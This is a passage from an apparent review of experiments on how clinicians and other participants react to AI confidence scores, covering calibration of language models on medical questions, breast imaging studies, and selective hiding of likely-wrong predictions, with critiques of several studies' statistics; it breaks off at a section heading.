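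The participants knew that their readings would not affect real patients, had no deadline, and had little opportunity to learn from experience with the AI. In routine practice, radiologists' responses to an AI can change considerably over time. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans as their hospital system introduced an AI that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned when the tool was reliable, or they may have stopped checking it as carefully.

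## Confidence scores that do not match how often the AI is right

The probabilities in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues were probably too high, but they still gave some information about which patients had a disease. In some other experiments, the scores were misleading or gave no information about which advice was right.

### A score drawn at random

Between April and September 2022, 220 physicians in the United States took part in an online experiment with simulated AI advice on chest X-rays. They included 132 radiologists and 88 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, and three quarters of them were residents. For each of eight cases, the physicians read a short clinical note, opened the X-ray and then received a diagnosis from what the researchers described as an AI about as good as an expert. The advice was wrong in two randomly chosen cases and right in the other six.

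Some physicians saw a box around the part of the image that supposedly supported the diagnosis. Others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition for comparison.

| Advice | Correct diagnoses with a box | Correct diagnoses with a comparison image |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Every X-ray appeared with correct advice for some physicians and wrong advice for others, so harder cases do not explain the gap. But the physicians did not record a diagnosis before seeing the advice, and no group read the X-rays without advice. Some of the errors would have happened anyway. For example, fewer than half of the physicians shown a comparison image correctly diagnosed one patient's rib fracture, even when the AI pointed it out.

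The confidence score was a random whole number between 65% and 94%, so advice marked 94% was no more likely to be right than advice marked 65%, and physicians who ignored the score lost no useful information. The experiment can therefore show only whether clinicians react to a score they have no particular reason to doubt, not that informative scores fail.

The AI's confidence score had no significant effect on how useful physicians found the advice or on how confident they were in their own diagnosis. When the advice was right, though, the score's effect on how well physicians did depended on the type of explanation and their expertise. Non-radiologists did better with a box than with a comparison image only if the score was high, and radiologists only if it was low. The researchers suggest that boxes with high scores swayed the non-radiologists, while radiologists were sceptical of comparison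 images with low scores.

That interaction is hard to attribute to the score itself, because the researchers also drew tighter boxes and chose more typical comparison images when the score was 80% or more. Physicians could have been reacting to the better explanation. The statistical evidence is also modest, with an adjusted p-value of 0.04. Only 429 readings involved wrong advice, probably too few to show whether a high score makes a wrong diagnosis more persuasive. All the physicians saw a score, so the study had no comparison with unscored advice. They also worked on a website without real time pressure.

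### What people do with high and low labels

People who are not clinicians react strongly to high and low confidence labels. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) asked 184 adults with an average age of 29 to solve 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer, labelled as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change their own. The AI was right on 10 of the 20 puzzles. In a pilot study, people had solved about 26% without help. Every AI answer had a confidence label, so this experiment also lacks a comparison with unlabelled advice. Fregosi and colleagues mention no time limit.

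On eight puzzles, the confidence label fitted the AI's answer because it was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one. On seven it was the reverse, and on the other five the label was medium. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points where the label fitted the answer and by 2 points where it was reversed.

Fregosi and colleagues call the two groups of puzzles "calibrated" and "miscalibrated", but even a perfectly calibrated AI is wrong on about one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, and this study would count each of those as miscalibrated. All the participants used the same AI, whose high or low confidence label matched whether its answer was right on 8 of 15 puzzles, barely better than a coin toss. The experiment therefore compares puzzles on which believing the label helped with puzzles on which it didn't, rather than a well-calibrated AI with a badly calibrated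 one. The difference in accuracy shows that people believed the labels.

Their mistakes changed with the label. Fregosi and colleagues used one index to measure automation bias, in people who started with the right answer and then saw wrong advice, and another to measure conservatism bias, in people who started with a wrong answer and then saw right advice. On both indices, a value below 1 means that most of these people ended up with the right answer, and a value above 1 that most ended up with a wrong one.

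| AI's stated confidence | Automation bias | Conservatism bias |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Medium | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| Low | 0.14 | 5.96 |

When the AI's confidence was labelled low, people were less likely to give up a right answer than when it was labelled high, but far more likely to keep a wrong one. Under-reliance causes more errors among people who solve only a quarter of the puzzles alone than it would among clinicians whose unaided diagnoses are usually right. Automation bias was also lower with the medium label than with the low one, which is odd if people simply trust an AI in proportion to its confidence. Everyone saw the same puzzles with the same labels in the same order, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of the pattern.

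Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, compared AIs that differed in calibration. They asked 126 people recruited online to tell apart photographs of New York, Chicago and San Francisco. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone. All three groups saw its confidence scores, which averaged 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third.

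Advice from the AI with an average confidence of 70% raised people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points. The gain was only 7.2 points with the overconfident AI, because people followed more of its wrong advice. It was 6.5 points with the underconfident AI, because they rejected more of its right advice. An average error of 10 points in the confidence score therefore removed roughly two fifths of the AI's benefit. Only about a quarter of the people in those two groups noticed a problem with the scores.

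In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people at the start whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them the correct answer after each of ten practice photographs. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the miscalibration, but their final accuracy was not significantly better than in the first experiment. People with the overconfident AI followed wrong advice less often but also rejected right advice more often. They distrusted the AI's answers as well as its scores, although the answers were as accurate as before. In a hospital, warning clinicians that a tool's confidence scores are too high may just replace over-reliance with under-reliance.

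### Learning to correct a misleading score

People can get better at judging whether an AI is right when they have more practice and its confidence score is the only useful information. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 online participants a one-second animation of coloured dots, along with an AI's judgment of which colour was most common and its confidence score. Participants had to decide whether the AI was right, but the colours were equally common, so only the score could help. After each of 50 trials, they immediately learned whether they had judged the AI correctly.

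The AI was right half the time in all four groups. Its confidence scores were centred on 50% in the standard group, shifted upwards in the second and downwards in the third. In the fourth they were reversed, so a high score meant the AI was probably wrong.

| Scores | Correct judgments, trials 1–10 | Correct judgments, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
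| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Participants who saw inflated scores accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers at first, but only 19% by the end. In the group that saw reversed scores, 44% of participants never learned to use them, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups.

Li and Steyvers described the learning with a model that uses log-odds, like the model of the radiologists:

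ln(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × ln(c / (1 − c))

- c is the AI's stated confidence.
- v is how likely the participant thinks the AI is to be right.
- b is the participant's general trust in the AI.
- w is how strongly the participant responds to the score. A negative w means treating high scores as a bad sign.

A score of 50% has log-odds of zero, so belief at that score depends only on b. Participants shown inflated scores started with an average b of 0.62, which means they thought answers marked 50% were right about 65% of the time. By the last trial, b had fallen to −1.9, which lowered that estimate to about 13%. This was closer to the truth, since the answers marked 50% in that group were almost always wrong.

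After each trial the model subtracts v from the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong). It adds a fraction of that difference, called the learning rate, to b. It also multiplies the difference by the score's log-odds and adds a fraction of the result, set by a second learning rate, to w. Suppose someone with a b of 0.62 is 85% sure of an answer and the AI turns out to be wrong. The learning rate for b after such mistakes was 0.46 in the inflated group, so b drops by 0.46 × 0.85, or 0.39, to 0.23. The person would now expect answers marked 50% to be right about 56% of the time instead of 65%.

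Among participants given reversed confidence scores, those who learned and those who didn't started with similar beliefs, but the learners changed w much faster, about 30 times as fast after the AI's mistakes.

Clinicians rarely work under the conditions of this experiment. Its scores were so informative that a perfect observer could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time. Participants got immediate feedback, whereas a radiologist may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right, or never find out. Clinicians also make their own judgments, and after a joint mistake they cannot easily tell whether the score was at fault. Practice could not have helped the physicians given random scores, because those scores had no pattern to learn.

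A developer with records of past outputs can adjust scores that run too high or too low before anyone sees them, so it would also be odd to leave this correction to the user.

### Percentages and frequencies

Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, made such an adjustment and tested whether it helped. They recruited 50 people, most of them young and none trained in diagnosing skin cancer, and taught them the basic warning signs. The participants judged 15 skin photographs, three of melanoma and 12 of harmless moles, before and after seeing the prediction of a real neural network, which was right on 12 of the 15. The participants received no feedback, and Cao and colleagues mention no time limit.

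This experiment did have a group that saw the predictions without any score. A second group saw the network's raw confidence, which averaged 88% on these images, and a third saw a calibrated percentage, which averaged 80%, the same as the network's accuracy. The fourth group saw the calibrated score as a frequency. For a score of 72%, they read that the AI would classify 72 out of 100 similar images as benign, and that 51 of those 72 would actually be benign.

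When their first answer differed from the AI's, participants who saw frequencies were more likely to switch if the AI's confidence was higher. Those who saw either kind of percentage switched about as readily at low confidence as at high. Calibration made no visible difference on its own, perhaps because it changed the percentages by only 8 points on average.

But showing frequencies did not clearly protect people from wrong advice. Participants who started with the right answer switched to the AI's wrong one in 44% of cases without a score, 50% with the raw percentage, 61% with the calibrated percentage and 57% with the frequency. There were only 86 such cases, so these differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.72), and the study could have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

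The network also classified one melanoma as benign with a raw confidence of 94%, which limited how much any score could help. Because 86% of participants had first judged that image to be cancer, it accounts for 43 of the 86 cases in which wrong advice could have changed a correct answer. Paying attention to the score would have made people more likely to follow the AI on that image.

The network's advice reduced errors from 353 to 249 out of 750 judgments across the four groups. The improvement came from false positives, which fell from 321 to 215 as people mistook fewer harmless moles for cancer. False negatives rose from 32 to 34.

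Frequencies also helped when participants and the AI agreed on a wrong answer. Participants who saw no score became 13 points more confident on average, while those who saw frequencies became slightly less confident. This could matter in a clinic, because a doctor with doubts is more likely to ask a colleague or order another test.

The advantage of the frequency display may not come only from the wording. Cao and colleagues calculated the frequency by squaring the confidence score, so 60% becomes 36 correct predictions in 100 and 90% becomes 81. This widens a difference of 30 points to 45, and people may have reacted to the larger difference. Zukerman and Maruf (2024), in *Communicating Uncertainty in Explanations of the Outcomes of Machine Learning Models*, also compared frequencies with percentages, but they described the AI more plainly, as correct in 180 out of 200 cases.

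Wording probably matters to doctors too. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (2026) cites an earlier test in which 79% of 160 gynaecologists failed to work out what a positive result in breast cancer screening meant. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025) describe frequencies as the gold standard for explaining a single test result, but say they may be less suitable for several tests in a row. A clinician who examines the patient and reads the scan before seeing the AI's output is closer to the situation with several tests.

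Later experiments with other displays of uncertainty have not found one that reliably helps people spot wrong advice. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty word by word in a language model's answer made people agree with it more without making them better at finding its errors. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells with an AI's uncertainty score in view, and they agreed with the AI in 12 of 30 responses to wrong predictions. Adding an explanation of the uncertainty made the experts more confident in right predictions and less confident in wrong predictions with high uncertainty, but it brought no such improvement for wrong predictions with low uncertainty.

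A more radical idea is to distort the displayed scores deliberately, so that people who misread probabilities in a predictable way end up with the right impression. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reports better decisions when scores from a calibrated model were adjusted for how people weigh probabilities. Fregosi and colleagues warn against exaggerated confidence in high-stakes settings, and this objection is strong in medicine. Clinicians who use a tool for years may learn to correct its scores, as Li and Steyvers's participants did, and a distortion designed for beginners would then mislead them.

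### Confidence that language models state on medical questions

A general-purpose language model will give a confidence score if a user asks for one, but the score may not reflect how often the model is right. Several tests from 2025 and 2026 compare these scores with the models' accuracy on medical questions, but they do not measure how clinicians respond to the scores.

In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models 655 questions from medical licensing exams, each in three wordings. The models were almost as confident when wrong as when right, and the weaker models tended to be more confident. *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* (2026) found much the same when it tested ChatGPT and Gemini on electrocardiograms of possible heart attacks, as did *Zero-shot multimodal large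 language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* (2026), which tested three older models on X-rays of children's wrists.

| Task | Model | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examination questions | Average of 12 models | 76.1% | 74.4% |
| Electrocardiograms | ChatGPT | 75.1% | 72.7% |
| Electrocardiograms | Gemini | 93.9% | 92.7% |
| Wrist X-rays | GPT-4o | 56.1% | 65.4% |
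| Wrist X-rays | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79.0% | 79.2% |
| Wrist X-rays | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.0% | 90.0% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a score of exactly 90 for 99.4% of the wrist images. GPT-4o mostly gave high scores when it reported a fracture and low ones when it didn't, so its score just repeated its answer. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (2026) tested answers to questions about radiology reports and found a correlation of at most 0.12 between confidence and accuracy. Grok gave 69% of its answers the maximum score of 10.

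Newer models appear better calibrated on examination questions. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked each of six models 2,000 questions from 20 specialties. To calculate expected calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence, measured the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averaged the gaps, weighting each group by its number of answers. The error, which is zero for perfect calibration, was 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.063 for GPT-5, 0.094 for Gemini 2.5 and 0.127 for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 ranked second of the six models in accuracy but fifth in calibration.

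A model that is right 98% of the time and always states 88% confidence has a calibration error of 0.10, but it is wrong only once in 50 answers. Boie and colleagues are therefore mistaken to infer from an error of 0.10 that at least one recommendation in ten is confidently wrong.

A low calibration error does not make a score useful either. The random scores in the chest X-ray experiment were spread evenly from 65% to 94%, and the advice was right 75% of the time at every level. These scores would have a calibration error of about 0.08, which is lower than the error of four of the six models that Boie and colleagues tested.

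A model can also be underconfident. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), the small model GPT-4.1-nano answered 93.5% of 108 questions correctly, but its average confidence was only 78.4%. Its calibration error of 0.151 was worse than that of any model in the larger test. Still, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one about 88% of the time. A clinician could use such scores to judge which answers are more likely to be right, and a developer could easily raise them to better match the model's accuracy. The 88% figure is encouraging but fragile, because it rests on only seven wrong answers.

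Good calibration on examination questions may not carry over to patients. In Boie and colleagues' study, skin disease was the best-calibrated specialty, with an average error of 0.041, compared with 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) tested three models on diagnosing skin conditions from patients' own photographs. The models' average confidence stayed between 4.1 and 4.2 out of 5, whether dermatologists had found the case easy or hard. Even at maximum confidence, the models agreed with the dermatologists only 47% to 67% of the time. If a clinic sent patients to a doctor only when the model's confidence was low, it would miss many of the difficult cases.

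Larger models are not always better calibrated. Boie and colleagues found lower calibration error in the full GPT-5 than in its two smaller versions, but *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that three families of open models were overconfident when answering questions about medical images, and that increasing model size did not fix this. On general questions, newer versions of some leading models are better calibrated. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), calibration error fell from 0.124 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 0.198 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a lighter model of the same generation, had an error of 0.344.

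A language model assigns a probability to each word it might produce, and developers can use the probability of its chosen answer as a confidence score instead of asking the model to state one. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025) found that these probabilities matched correctness better than stated confidence did for every model tested, although the difference was small for GPT-4o.

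Extra training can also improve the stated scores. Carman (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, trained two small open models to give better confidence scores on questions about medical images. Calibration error fell by at least 60%, the scores became at least 26% better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and the models' answers were no less accurate.

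## Breast imaging with AI confidence and risk estimates

Some breast imaging studies gave clinicians an AI's confidence or its estimate of cancer risk along with its reading. They come closer to showing how clinicians respond to such information than a language model's confidence on examination questions does. In Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, 28 clinicians in the United States diagnosed breast ultrasound images. The results give little support to the paper's conclusion that high confidence scores made the clinicians over-reliant on the AI and less accurate.

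### Five stages in a fixed order

The participants were 17 radiologists, five oncologists and six others involved in breast cancer care. They averaged about nine years' experience and worked online without supervision. Rezaeian and colleagues mention no time limit. The AI used one neural network to outline suspicious areas and another to classify each image as healthy, benign tumour or malignant tumour. It was trained on a public set of 780 ultrasound images and was right 81% of the time.

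Every clinician went through the same five stages in the same order, with ten images in each. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024) reports the accuracy at each stage of what appears to be the same experiment.

| Stage | What the clinicians saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The image alone | Significantly lower than with the AI |
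| 2 | The AI's diagnosis | 73.6% |
| 3 | The same, plus a probability for each of the three diagnoses | 74.1% |
| 4 | The same, plus the tumour's estimated location | 66.3% |
| 5 | The same, with high- and low-confidence areas marked in the location | 66.8% |

To study the effect of confidence, Rezaeian and colleagues classed each image in stages 3 to 5 as high confidence if the highest of its three probabilities was at least 90%, and as low confidence otherwise. They compared both groups of images with stage 2, in which the same clinicians saw diagnoses without a score. Clinicians rated their trust and agreement on five-point scales.

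| Outcome, compared with no score | Low confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.16 points lower (p = 0.023) | 0.10 points higher (p = 0.169) |
| Agreement with the AI | 0.19 points lower (p = 0.005) | 0.11 points higher (p = 0.121) |
| Time per image | About 50% longer (p = 0.009) | About 5% shorter (p = 0.818) |
| Accuracy | 8.7 percentage points lower (p = 0.675) | 1.5 percentage points lower (p = 0.020) |

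When the AI reported low confidence, clinicians trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer over the image, as designers hope. But the low score may not explain the extra time, because an AI tends to be unsure about images that are hard to read, and clinicians would probably slow down over those images without any score. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to show the same image with a high score to some clinicians and a low score to others. Rezaeian and colleagues also do not report whether high-confidence predictions were right more often than low-confidence ones, so readers cannot tell whether the extra caution was justified.

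### The claim that high confidence caused over-reliance

High confidence scores raised trust by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. The increase was not statistically significant, although the paper's abstract says the scores "substantially increased trust". Agreement with the AI did not rise significantly either, which weakens a claim about over-reliance, because people who rely on an AI more should agree with it more.

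The accuracy figures probably contain a reporting error. A fall of 1.5 percentage points is significant in the table, while a fall of 8.7 points is nowhere near significant. That could happen if the estimate for low confidence were far more uncertain, but the other outcomes suggest it was not. The uncertainty of an estimate, called its standard error, can be recovered from the published figures:

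standard error = size of the effect / z

Here z is the number of standard errors that corresponds to the p-value, so z is 0.42 for p = 0.675 and 2.33 for p = 0.020. The standard error for accuracy is therefore about 21 points (8.7 / 0.42) for low confidence and about 0.6 points (1.5 / 2.33) for high confidence, a more than 30-fold difference. For trust, agreement and time, the standard errors for low and high confidence differ by only about 5%.

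The mismatch disappears if two numbers in the table were swapped. An effect of 8.7 points with p = 0.020 has a standard error of 3.7 points, and an effect of 1.5 points with p = 0.675 has one of 3.6. But either the p-values or the effects could have been swapped. If it was the p-values, accuracy fell significantly when the AI's confidence was low, which is the opposite of what the paper claims. If it was the effects, accuracy fell by 8.7 points when confidence was high, a larger drop than the paper reports.

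The other outcomes slightly favour the explanation that the effects were swapped, rather than the p-values. Their standard errors are all 4% to 5% larger for high confidence than for low. Swapping the effects for accuracy also makes its standard error larger for high confidence, while swapping the p-values makes it larger for low confidence. This is only weak evidence, because the differences are small and the figures are rounded. The abstract of the journal version, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2026), repeats the claims about trust and over-reliance.

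Even a fall of 8.7 points would not show that confidence scores caused over-reliance. Accuracy hardly changed when the probabilities first appeared in stage 3 (p = 0.835). It dropped in stage 4, when the AI began to mark the tumour's location. The clinicians may have been tired, poor location estimates may have misled them, or the last 20 images may have been harder. Because everyone saw the stages in the same order, the experiment cannot separate these explanations from the effect of the scores. The probabilities also seem to have made the AI less convincing overall, since clinicians rated it as less accurate in stage 3 than in stage 2.

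The scoring makes over-reliance an even less likely explanation. In the stages with AI, clinicians entered a diagnosis only if they disagreed with the AI's suggestion. Otherwise, Rezaeian and colleagues counted the AI's diagnosis as theirs. A clinician who always agreed would therefore have scored the same as the AI, which is about 81% accurate on typical images. The clinicians' averages were between 66% and 74%. Unless the AI did much worse than usual on these images, following it more closely would have made the clinicians more accurate, and their errors came at least partly from rejecting correct suggestions.

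This scoring also complicates the finding that clinicians were more accurate in every stage with AI than in the unaided stage. In stage 1, clinicians had to choose among three diagnoses, but in later stages they could be scored as correct for mildly agreeing with a correct suggestion. Rezaeian and colleagues do not explain how they scored neutral ratings, which may have been common, since the average agreement in stage 2 was 3.2 and neutral was 3. They also do not report accuracy separately for right and wrong suggestions. With 28 clinicians, ten images per stage and an AI that is usually right, there may have been too few wrong suggestions to do so.

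### Misleading estimates of cancer risk

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues did separate right advice from wrong in a simulation published in October 2026, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. They gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented patients, each with an AI's estimate of cancer risk. ChatGPT-4 Turbo wrote the cases, and two radiologists checked and edited them. The residents saw no images, so they only had to interpret findings already described for them, unlike the radiologists in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

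For each patient, residents chose a BI-RADS category and a management plan. The two are closely linked, as *How Does ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Change the Radiologist’s Approach?* (2026) explains. Categories 1 and 2 mean a normal or benign result with essentially no chance of cancer, and the patient returns to routine screening. Category 3 means probably benign, with at most a 2% chance of cancer, and the patient has another scan in six months. Category 4 means suspicious, with a chance anywhere from 2% to 95%, and category 5 means a chance of at least 95%. Both normally lead to a biopsy.

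Five of the cases were benign, five intermediate and five malignant. Each case had two versions, one with a suitable risk estimate and one with a misleading estimate that differed from it by 33 to 80 percentage points. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues randomly assigned residents to one of two sets of cases, so that each resident saw every patient once and each version went to half of the residents. About half of the estimates each resident saw were misleading, far more than a hospital would tolerate from a real tool. The residents answered on an online form, with no supervision and apparently no time limit.

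Ten of the residents were in their first three years of training. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging.

| Residents | Answer | Correct with a suitable estimate | Correct with a misleading estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stage | BI-RADS category | 57.3% | 38.7% |
| Early-stage | Management | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced | BI-RADS category | 88.0% | 85.3% |
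| Advanced | Management | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| All | BI-RADS category | 72.7% | 62.0% |
| All | Management | 84.0% | 67.3% |

Nearly all of the harm from misleading estimates was among the early-stage residents. In malignant cases, they chose the right plan 23 times out of 25 with a suitable estimate, but only 12 out of 25 with a misleading one. In clinical practice, many of those errors would be missed or delayed cancer diagnoses.

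### The right category with the wrong plan

Dusunceli Atman and colleagues argue that the misleading estimates affected management more than diagnosis. When residents chose the right BI-RADS category despite a misleading estimate, they still changed management to follow the estimate in 19.4% of cases. They chose the wrong category but the right plan in only 4.3% of evaluations.

If these figures are right, errors moved from the diagnosis to the treatment decision. For example, a resident might correctly assign category 4 to a jagged, suspicious mass but order a follow-up scan instead of a biopsy because the AI's estimate is low.

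But these figures conflict with the totals in the same paper. Residents who saw misleading estimates chose the right category in 93 of 150 evaluations and the right plan in 101. If 19.4% of the 93, or 18, had the wrong plan, then at most 75 evaluations had both answers right. The other 26 or more correct plans must have accompanied a wrong category, which is at least 17% of all evaluations, not the reported 4.3%. There were eight more correct plans than correct categories, so whatever the exact numbers, evaluations with a wrong category and the right plan must have outnumbered the reverse by eight.

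The accuracy figures still give some evidence of a shift. Misleading estimates lowered management accuracy by 16.7 percentage points (p = 0.008) and category accuracy by 10.7 points (p = 0.060). However, the two drops differ by nine answers out of 150, and their confidence intervals overlap heavily.

The early-stage residents' categories and plans often didn't match even when the AI was right. In malignant cases with a suitable estimate, they chose the right plan 23 times but the right category only 11 times, so they often recommended a biopsy after assigning a category that doesn't call for one. Some of the mismatches with misleading estimates may come from inexperience with the BI-RADS scale. Errors in diagnosis could plausibly carry over into management, but this simulation does not establish that they do.

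### Whether the number was to blame

Dusunceli Atman and colleagues randomised the two versions, so misleading AI advice probably caused the lower accuracy. But they cannot attribute it to the displayed percentage, because the percentage always came with a written "AI interpretation" that pointed to the same conclusion. A resident who ordered the wrong follow-up may have been persuaded by the percentage, the interpretation or both. Separating their effects would require one group that saw only the interpretation and another that saw only the percentage.

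The percentages also fit BI-RADS poorly. The simulation treated a risk of 0% to 32% as low, 33% to 66% as intermediate and 67% to 100% as high, and matched intermediate risk to category 3. In BI-RADS, category 3 ends at 2%, and a patient with a 40% chance of cancer needs a biopsy. If the AI misleadingly gave a malignant case a 40% risk, a resident who took that number literally would still have ordered the biopsy. A resident who ordered a follow-up scan instead may have been following the written interpretation, or may have been reassured that 40% is far from 100%. If the AI gave an intermediate case a supposedly suitable estimate of 50%, a resident who ordered a biopsy would have been following BI-RADS, but the researchers would have marked the answer wrong.

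No residents worked without AI, so part of the gap may have arisen because suitable estimates helped. Residents answered only once, after seeing the estimate, so when Dusunceli Atman and colleagues write that residents "altered" their management, they are inferring a change from a plan that matched the AI's wrong suggestion.

The residents noticed that something was wrong with many of the misleading estimates. Their median confidence in the AI's estimate was 4 out of 5 when it was suitable and 2 when it was misleading. For misleading estimates, the median was 1 among advanced residents and 3 among early-stage residents. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues take this as a sign that residents can recognise a conflict with the AI and still follow its estimate. That may be true of some early-stage residents, but the medians cannot show it, because the residents who doubted an estimate may not have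 been the ones who followed it.

### Changing the reading or only the confidence

AI advice can also change how sure a clinician feels about a reading without changing the reading itself. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) studied this in ten radiology residents in Romania with three to 12 months' experience of breast imaging. The residents first read mammograms of 223 breasts without AI, giving a BI-RADS category and rating their confidence from 1 to 5. Four weeks later, they could revise their answers with the AI's output in view. The gap would have helped them forget the images, but Cîrlig and colleagues showed them their original answers.

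The AI was BreastView, a commercial product that marks suspicious areas and rates its findings as low, medium or high suspicion, or reports none. These levels are coarser than a percentage. Every resident saw them, so the study cannot show what the levels added to the marks. Cîrlig and colleagues do not report how often each level was right or mention a time limit.

Residents changed the category in 216 of 2,230 readings (9.7%) and changed only their confidence in another 325 (14.6%). For each change, they chose one of three reasons.

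| Reason | Category changed | Only confidence changed |
|---|---|---|
| The AI highlighted a finding they had overlooked | 36.6% | 5.5% |
| They trusted the AI over their initial judgment | 32.4% | 83.4% |
| Other or unclear | 31.0% | 11.1% |

About a third of the category changes therefore came from something residents could see in the image when they looked again. Another third came from trust in the AI, which is closer to automation bias, although trusting it would have been right in some of those cases.

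The 83.4% figure is harder to interpret because a resident who keeps the same category has not put the AI's judgment above their own. When confidence rose, the most likely reason is that the AI agreed with the resident, but the list had no option for that. Residents may have chosen "trust in AI" as the closest available answer, so the figure is weak evidence of how many would have followed the AI against their own judgment.

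The AI's level of suspicion affected the direction of the changes. After a high-suspicion result, residents raised the category 63 times and lowered it three times. After a result of no findings, they lowered it 67 times and raised it 12 times. Residents were much more likely to change a reading when they had been unsure of it. When they had first rated their confidence at 2, they changed the reading 27.0% of the time, but when they had rated it at 5, they did so only 3.6% of the time.

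Of the 216 changes, 131 moved closer to the category that two experienced breast radiologists had agreed on, and 80 moved further away. Exact agreement with these experts rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%, which was not significant. The residents improved more at the threshold for biopsy. Before seeing the AI's output, they gave category 4 or 5 to 72.0% of the breasts that the experts had put in those categories. Afterwards, they did so for 82.3%, with almost no change in false positives. These figures measure agreement with experts, whereas screening trials can use biopsies and follow-up to check for cancer.

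Confidence rose much more than exact agreement did. Residents rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 70.0% of readings without the AI and in 81.3% with it. Higher confidence does harm mainly when the reading is wrong, and an experiment that counts only changed diagnoses will miss that harm. Cîrlig and colleagues had no group that read the mammograms a second time without AI, so some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the same images again with the earlier answers at hand.

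## Hiding the predictions that are likely to be wrong

If clinicians follow weak advice even when it carries a low confidence score, a designer can use selective prediction to hide that advice. Researchers have mostly tested this by simulation. They collect decisions that clinicians made with and without AI, then calculate what would have happened if the clinicians had seen only some of the AI's predictions. They assume that a clinician who knows a prediction has been withheld will decide exactly as if there were no AI. The proposal by Agarwal and colleagues to leave uncertain X-rays to a radiologist alone depends on the same assumption, because their unaided radiologists did not know which cases had uncertain AI predictions.

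### An early proposal from knee scans

In an experiment published in 2023, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for torn ligaments on 200 knee MRI scans. They read every scan twice, once with AI and once without, and waited two weeks between rounds. Nine were specialists in sports medicine, 16 were training in it and 15 were other orthopaedic doctors.

The AI's diagnoses came with an unusually well-grounded confidence score. The researchers divided the AI's outputs into nine ranges and showed how often it had been right in each range on 2,273 earlier scans. They also showed the clinicians examples of right and wrong diagnoses, and warned them not to depend on the AI when its confidence was low. No group saw the diagnoses without scores, and the researchers mention no time limit.

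Average accuracy rose from 87.2% without the AI to 96.4% with it. When the AI was right, clinicians corrected about 97% of the errors they had made alone. When the AI was wrong, they gave wrong answers on about 24% of the readings they had gotten right alone. These 132 errors made up 45.5% of all clinicians' errors with the AI. In interviews afterwards, clinicians denied that the AI had misled them.

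The AI misled clinicians most often where it displayed a confidence of only 25%, and in that range they were less accurate with the AI than without it. An accurately low score and an explicit warning were not enough to make them discard bad advice. Mid-range probabilities did similar harm in the chest X-ray experiment.

The researchers therefore proposed hiding the AI's diagnosis on the 16 of 200 scans where it was more likely to mislead clinicians than to correct them. They estimated the effect by replacing the AI-assisted readings of those scans with the same clinicians' unaided readings.

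| Readings out of 8,000 | Every diagnosis shown | Risky diagnoses hidden |
|---|---|---|
| AI misled the clinician | 132 | 77 |
| AI corrected the clinician | 833 | 806 |
| All errors | 290 | 265 |

The 8.6% fall in total errors is modest and probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers tested the rule on the same readings they used to choose what to hide. More than half of the misled readings came from diagnoses that the rule would still have shown. A rule based on the AI's own output cannot hide errors that look the same as its correct predictions.

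### What clinicians did when the AI deferred

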